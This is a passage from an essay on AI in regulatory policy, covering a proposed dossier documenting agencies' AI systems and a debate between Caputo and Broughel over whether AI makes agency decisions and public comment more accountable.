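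Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier" in which agencies would have to document each AI system they rely on, including its purpose, data, test results, changes and the officials responsible for it. Courts could review the dossier, and agencies would have to give public notice of any change that significantly altered a system's results. If an update moved a model's usual discount rate from 2% to 3%, for instance, an agency could detect it by rerunning a fixed set of old analyses. But the dossier would describe the system, not each calculation, so a reader would still need a register of the parameters used in each analysis.

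### Better decisions or better justifications

Caputo and the economist James Broughel, who has worked at free-market think tanks, disagreed in August 2026 about whether such openness would improve what governments do. Caputo had argued in the magazine Pax Machina that AI could make government more capable and easier to scrutinise. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, replied that agencies are held back by their incentives more than by a shortage of information. He argues that officials mostly shape decisions out of public view and that the public sees a formality. Caputo assumes that agencies display the reasons they actually used. If they don't, more capable tools will produce better-looking justifications for the same decisions.

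Broughel also expects AI to make public comments a less useful source of facts for agencies. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 federal offices, almost all said that public comments had led to substantive changes in final rules. A detailed comment used to take a lot of work to write, so it suggested that the sender had something at stake and something useful to say. With AI, anyone can produce an expert-sounding comment with little effort. Broughel compares this to the economist George Akerlof's used-car market, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer low prices for all of them and the owners of good cars stop selling. If agencies start giving every comment less weight, engineers who know what new pipes cost will stop writing. Investigators in New York found that, even before generative AI, nearly 18 million of 22 million comments on a 2017 internet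 rule were fabricated.

Caputo's article proposes remedies such as confirming that each comment comes from a real person and counting duplicates only as a sign of public interest. He admits agencies could use AI to explain their proposals in a slanted way, so he would require them to present credible alternatives with the strongest arguments for each. In his reply to Broughel, he agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks very capable AI could create those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agency decisions directly.

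Broughel's point about hidden motives is less of a problem for a cost-benefit analysis than for other kinds of explanation. If an agency privately chose a 7% discount rate because it wanted a rule to fail, anyone can still see the rate and recalculate the result at 3%. His argument applies better to what an agency doesn't publish. If one in ten runs of a model gives the answer an official wants, twenty runs have an 88% chance of producing it at least once, and the official can publish that run and delete the others. The published version might pass every check of its arithmetic, sources and consistency. Only a record of all the runs, or an opponent's own analysis, would reveal the selection.

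AI could let a congressional aide or a small campaign group look for errors like those researchers reported in EPA's analysis of its vehicle repeal, and do it much more cheaply, as Caputo hopes. But EPA stood by its analysis even after the researchers had corrected it, and Caputo concedes that AI can't make legislators oversee agencies if they don't want to.

Broughel proposes holding agencies accountable for outcomes. Outcomes could be used to check the estimated cost of the pipes and, after a few decades, perhaps the estimated number of deaths, but they cannot prove a discount rate wrong. The public can only ask the agency why it chose that rate and recalculate the result with others.
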